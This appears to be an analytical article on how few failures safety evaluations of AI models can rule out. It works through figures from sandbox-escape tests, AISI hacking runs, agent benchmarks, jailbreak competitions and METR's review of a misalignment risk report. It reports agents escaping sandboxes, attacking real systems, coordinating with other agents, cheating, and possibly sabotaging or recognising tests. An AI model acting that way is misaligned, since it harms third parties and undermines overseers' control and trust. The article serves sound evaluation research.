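In July 2026, Kaur audited eight test sets that people cite as evidence that a model is safe to deploy. The smallest, XSTest, has 250 items and the largest, a version of SafetyBench, has 2,100. They test single replies rather than agents, but the arithmetic is the same if each item is an independent trial. The table shows how often a model with a given rate of harmful replies would produce none during a test.

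| True rate of harm | 250 items (XSTest) | 520 items (AdvBench) | 2,100 items (SafetyBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | below 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% |

A clean result on AdvBench is good evidence against a rate of one in 100 but almost none against one in 10,000, because a model with that lower rate would pass 95% of the time. The 95% upper limits on the rate after a clean result are 1.19%, 0.57% and 0.14% for the three sizes.

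The 0.14% is of limited use because SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, and a perfect score on them doesn't bound how often the model writes something harmful. XSTest doesn't bound this either, because its 250 prompts are all safe and it measures how often a model refuses them.

Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes even more items. Kaur calculates that if the new model halves a 1% harm rate, AdvBench would detect the improvement only 23% of the time and the 2,100-item suite 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

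### Four prompts out of 328

In a preliminary review, Kaur also examined nine documents in which developers describe their models, from the GPT-4 report of 2023 to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 of May 2025. Only one result gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials, and no document described how strongly the outcomes depended on each other. More recent system cards may include more of this information.

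Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows why both numbers matter. Anthropic gave the model 328 harmful prompts that it had held back from training. On four of them, the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt counts as one trial, the observed rate is 1.2% and the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is 2.77%.

But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the rate users experience is the rate per response. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the number is between 4 and 20, and the observed rate per response is between 0.24% and 1.2%.

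Counting four harmful responses in 1,640 would give an upper limit of 0.56%, which the card doesn't support. According to the card, about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were affected, so responses to the same prompt were clearly related. The 2.77% limit also holds for individual responses, because the chance that one response is harmful can't exceed the chance that at least one of five is. The most doubtful assumption is that the 328 prompts resemble what people send to the model.

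### A clean result on ForesightSafety-SAGE

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 1,072 scenarios with simulated tools. In one scenario, the agent processes building permits. A summary states that a building has passed all its inspections, but the source records show that the fire-safety inspection is still open. Another model plays a user who spends up to four turns pressing the agent to close the permit anyway. One agent closed it, and the judge marked the episode unsafe.

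Each agent faces every scenario twice, once with instructions saying it is trusted to work independently and once with instructions warning that actions outside normal operations are strictly prohibited. The total is 2,144 episodes per agent.

No agent came close to zero unsafe episodes. The average share of unsafe episodes was 47.1%. Two Claude models had the lowest shares, under 10%, and Llama-3.3-70B had the highest, over 80%. But the evaluation's design still shows how much a result of zero would have certified.

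| Unit | Number | 95% limit if all were clean |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | 2,144 | 0.14% |
| Scenario | 1,072 | 0.28% |
| Scenario family | 16 | 17% |

The first row treats the two episodes of each scenario as unrelated, an assumption the second row doesn't need. The second row also gives the right limit for a company that never includes the warning, because only the 1,072 episodes without it are relevant to that company.

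The third row gives the cautious answer for kinds of risk the test doesn't include. The scenarios belong to 16 families, such as "objective drift" and "reward hacking", with 67 in each. For each family, people wrote seven examples, a language model used them to generate 100 more, and a filter kept 60 of those. Scenarios that come from the same seven examples may well produce the same outcome. Even the 17% is only a rough guide, because Jia and colleagues chose the families deliberately rather than at random.

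Scoring is the weakest part of the evidence for a limit as low as 0.14%. GPT-5.4 expanded the scenarios, built the tools, played the pushy user and was the main judge, so it could overlook the same danger in each role. When three other models also judged the episodes, most pairs of judges agreed more than 85% of the time. That is enough agreement to rank agents whose unsafe rates range from under 10% to over 80%, but not enough for a certificate that depends on whether an agent committed zero violations or three.

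### Anthropic's sandbox figures

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

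Computing a limit from these percentages requires the number of scenarios. The percentages probably come from Siren, a test that gives an agent a routine task in a flawed sandbox and places something useful outside it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) presented the test two weeks after the release of Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that it has 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios.

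If the two percentages rest on 1,700 scenarios with one run each, 3.1% is about 53 scenarios, with a 95% upper limit of 3.9%. For Mythos 5, 39% is about 663 scenarios, with an upper limit of about 41%. If the sandbox decided the outcome, the evidence would be only 26 independent results, and one bad sandbox among them would give an upper limit of 17%.

The choice of event changes the rate more than any of this. Siren separates three events, and the newest models have very different rates for each:

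- The agent reaches outside the sandbox, or tries to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.
- It uses what it finds there. The 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 appears to be this rate.
- It uses what it finds without reasonable authorization in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios. For Mythos 5, this rate was 25.8%.

In Siren, Anthropic described the sandbox and its rules in the instructions, gave the agents a tool for reporting flaws, and turned on "auto mode", which checks each action before it runs. With all three in place, the rate of unauthorized use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5.

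Zero failures in 1,700 scenarios would support an upper limit of 0.18% on the failure rate if each scenario counts as one trial, or 10.9% if each sandbox does. But O'Rahilly and Kaviani explain that Anthropic used Siren to tune auto mode as well as to test it. If the same scenarios served both purposes, the absence of failures partly reflects the tuning, and the formula for a fixed agent doesn't apply. Testing on new sandboxes would show whether the result holds for scenarios that weren't used in tuning.

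None of these rates estimates what happens in ordinary use. Anthropic built the scenarios to be tempting and ran them without the safeguards in its products, and it warns against reading the results as real-world probabilities. The models may also have recognized that they were being tested. The test is therefore good for comparing models and safeguards, but it can't show whether a limit of 0.1% or one in 10,000 holds in deployment, even though a rate of 3.1% is 31 times the first limit and 310 times the second.

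### The UK AI Security Institute's hacking runs

The hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project was part of a larger test, and AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. The event counted here is an action against real people or organizations that went beyond the exercise. AISI found 19 such actions in ten runs. The limit is on the probability of the event per run, so the relevant count is ten.

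| Model | Runs with a violation | Observed rate | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 12.9% |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 6.6% |

The last row does not certify any individual model, because the five models averaged only about nine runs each. Nine runs without a failure support an upper limit of 28% on a model's failure rate.

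Independence between runs is the most doubtful assumption here. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. If linked runs count as one group, the three days of testing may amount to a single trial with a violation, which would make the upper limit 100%.

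The runs also differed in ways that AISI hadn't planned. In some, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to the agent unless it went outside the exercise. AISI discovered the attack because its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. The test's own scoring would have missed it, so the results need a wide margin for missed violations.

The number of runs is clearer in the follow-up experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues. GPT-5.5 made no attack in 100 simulated exercises, which puts an upper limit of 2.95% on its attack rate. Mythos 5 attacked in 60%, for a limit of about 68%. When the heading told it not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in three of 25 samples, for a limit of 28%. GPT-5.5's limit may not apply to exercises without the practical obstacles that held the model back.

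Finding no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate unless the number of runs is known. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed case of any of four models sabotaging safety research while working as a coding assistant. The upper limit on each model's sabotage rate would be 2.95% if it did 100 independent runs and 0.1% if it did 3,000. Two of the models often refused to take part in the research, and those runs can't show whether the model would have sabotaged it. UK AISI adds that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident of success.

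### Very large denominators

Some published figures rest on millions of cases but are still little help in predicting the next run. After finding four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). For four incidents in 481 million transcripts, the Clopper-Pearson formula gives an upper limit of about one in 53 million.

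That number is not a useful bound, because most of the 481 million transcripts, which include routine training runs and helper agents' logs, gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought the model might have had internet access during a hacking test. It found three incidents, which would give a limit of one in 18,000. The observed rates in the two scans differ by a factor of about 2,600, almost entirely because the scans covered different kinds of transcripts.

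All four incidents also had the same cause, a faulty setup that connected the model to the internet in one outside partner's evaluations. More transcripts from other sources can't show how often such a fault occurs.

Detection was also imperfect. The first scan missed a group of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access, and the fourth incident was among them. The wider scan found all four known incidents again, but with so few incidents, we can only be 95% confident that it detects at least 47% of them. Allowing for a detection rate that low would roughly double any upper limit on the incident rate.

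The rate of unwanted actions per completion can be much lower than the rate per run. In its account of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that one group of unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one response by the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in a run. If each run has 100 completions and no run has more than one completion with an unwanted action, 0.01% of completions corresponds to 1% of runs.

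Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows a similar contrast for people who attack models. In a public competition in November 2026, participants sent 5.7 million messages and got past a model's safeguards 157,308 times (2.8%), but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) succeeded at least once. A developer who wants to know whether a determined attacker will get through needs the rate per participant. Kaur similarly argues that an expert tester who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous reply, has done one trial, not 100.

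The tracker also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 0.8%, averaged over 25 scenarios. Without an assumption about how much scenarios vary, results from 25 of them can't support an upper limit below 11.3% on the cheating rate in new scenarios, however many runs each one gets.

### What long runs would cost

Jia and colleagues completed 25,728 episodes across 12 agents, so tens of thousands of short runs are feasible. AISI's exercise had only 122 long runs, and certifying a rate below 0.1% for one model would take about 25 times as many.

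The price of a long run depends on the model, the number of tokens and the environment, so the table uses two assumed prices. At an average of $5 per million tokens, a run that processes two million tokens costs $10 and one that processes 20 million costs $100. The table also uses an assumed run time of eight hours, with 100 runs in parallel.

| Clean runs | 95% limit | Cost at $10 a run | Cost at $100 a run | Time |
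|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $30,000 | $300,000 | 10 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $300,000 | $3 million | 100 days |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | $3 million | $30 million | 2.7 years |

A large developer could afford the tests in any row of the table. With 1,000 copies instead of 100, even the last row would take only 100 days. The cost becomes prohibitive when the limit has to cover a whole deployment. Showing that the total risk over a million deployed runs is below 1% takes about 298 million test runs, or roughly $3 billion at $10 each.

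Reviewing test runs by hand can cost more than producing them. Jia and colleagues paid students $35 an hour to label episodes. At that wage, spending half an hour on each of 3,000 long transcripts would cost $52,500, compared with $30,000 for the runs themselves at $10 each. At the *ScopeBench* judge's false-alarm rate, about 285 runs would be flagged, and reading only those would cost about $5,000. Security experts would charge more than students.

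The bill also comes due again with every new version, which for the leading developers now means every few weeks or months.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Given these numbers, the leading developers understandably base their claims about catastrophic risk on other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Two of the argument's eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to have kept strong abilities hidden, and that a severe, pervasive and unknown flaw in their goals is very unlikely. Others concern safeguards, such as monitoring, that would limit the damage if a model misbehaved.

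These claims use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" rather than limits calculated from a number of runs. The evidence for them includes experience with earlier models, experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models badly, and an assessment of the current models' behavior.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call the review relatively lightweight. They ran no tests for it and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback.

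The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the quality of the safeguards or training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have believed.

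An argument from capability can establish that the probability of a violation is zero, which counting runs can't do. If an agent is unable to carry out a certain harm, it won't do so even in a billion runs. In the Bayesian calculations for a million-run deployment, a 90% belief that violations are impossible reduced the required testing from 99 million runs to 3.4 million. METR's judgment is a belief of this kind, but it doesn't include a probability that could be used in the formula.

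The argument also goes out of date quickly, because it must be judged again for each more capable model and gets weaker as capabilities grow. METR (2026) assessed one relevant ability of Mythos 5.1, doing AI research, mainly from information that Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access.

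METR itself said it was not confident that its methods in the August review would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This is the hardest problem with the review. A judge can also miss violations, but a team can measure how often by planting violations and counting how many the judge catches. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how often a review like this would wrongly conclude that the risk is low.

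### The counts a report should publish

Kaur proposes a reporting template with more than 20 entries for each type of harm and observes that filling it in is mostly a matter of reporting rather than new measurement. For an agent test, a reader who wants to compute a limit needs at least the following:

- the event, the rule for scoring it, and whether the team fixed both before testing
- the unit of one trial, such as a response, a run or a group of linked runs
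- the number of different tasks, the number of templates or families they come from, and the number of runs of each task
- the number of violations as a whole number, and how many occurred on each task
- the number of runs that the team excluded, or in which the agent crashed or refused, with the reasons
- how many known violations the judge received and how many it caught
- how many versions of the agent the team tried on the same tasks, which settings it tuned on them, and when it had planned to stop
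- the permissions, safeguards and instructions that differed from deployment

A percentage can't replace the numbers of failures and runs, because a rate of 0% may mean no failures in 20 runs or none in 20,000. The 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is 14% in the first case and 0.015% in the second.

Kaur also asks teams to try their test on a positive control, a model known to be capable of the harm. If the test finds the harm in nine out of ten attempts on that model and in only one out of ten on an acceptable one, a single failure to find it provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the tested model is acceptable. A fixed set of prompts that elicits a harmful reply once in 1,000 replies from the riskier model would need about 4,400 harmless replies to provide as much evidence. If the test finds the harm equally often in both models, a failure to find it is no evidence. Developers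 often build such reference models, but they almost never publish how often the test succeeds on them.

Most of these numbers are already in the team's logs when it writes its report. For the Claude 2 result, Anthropic would have had to add only the number of harmful responses to each of the four flagged prompts.
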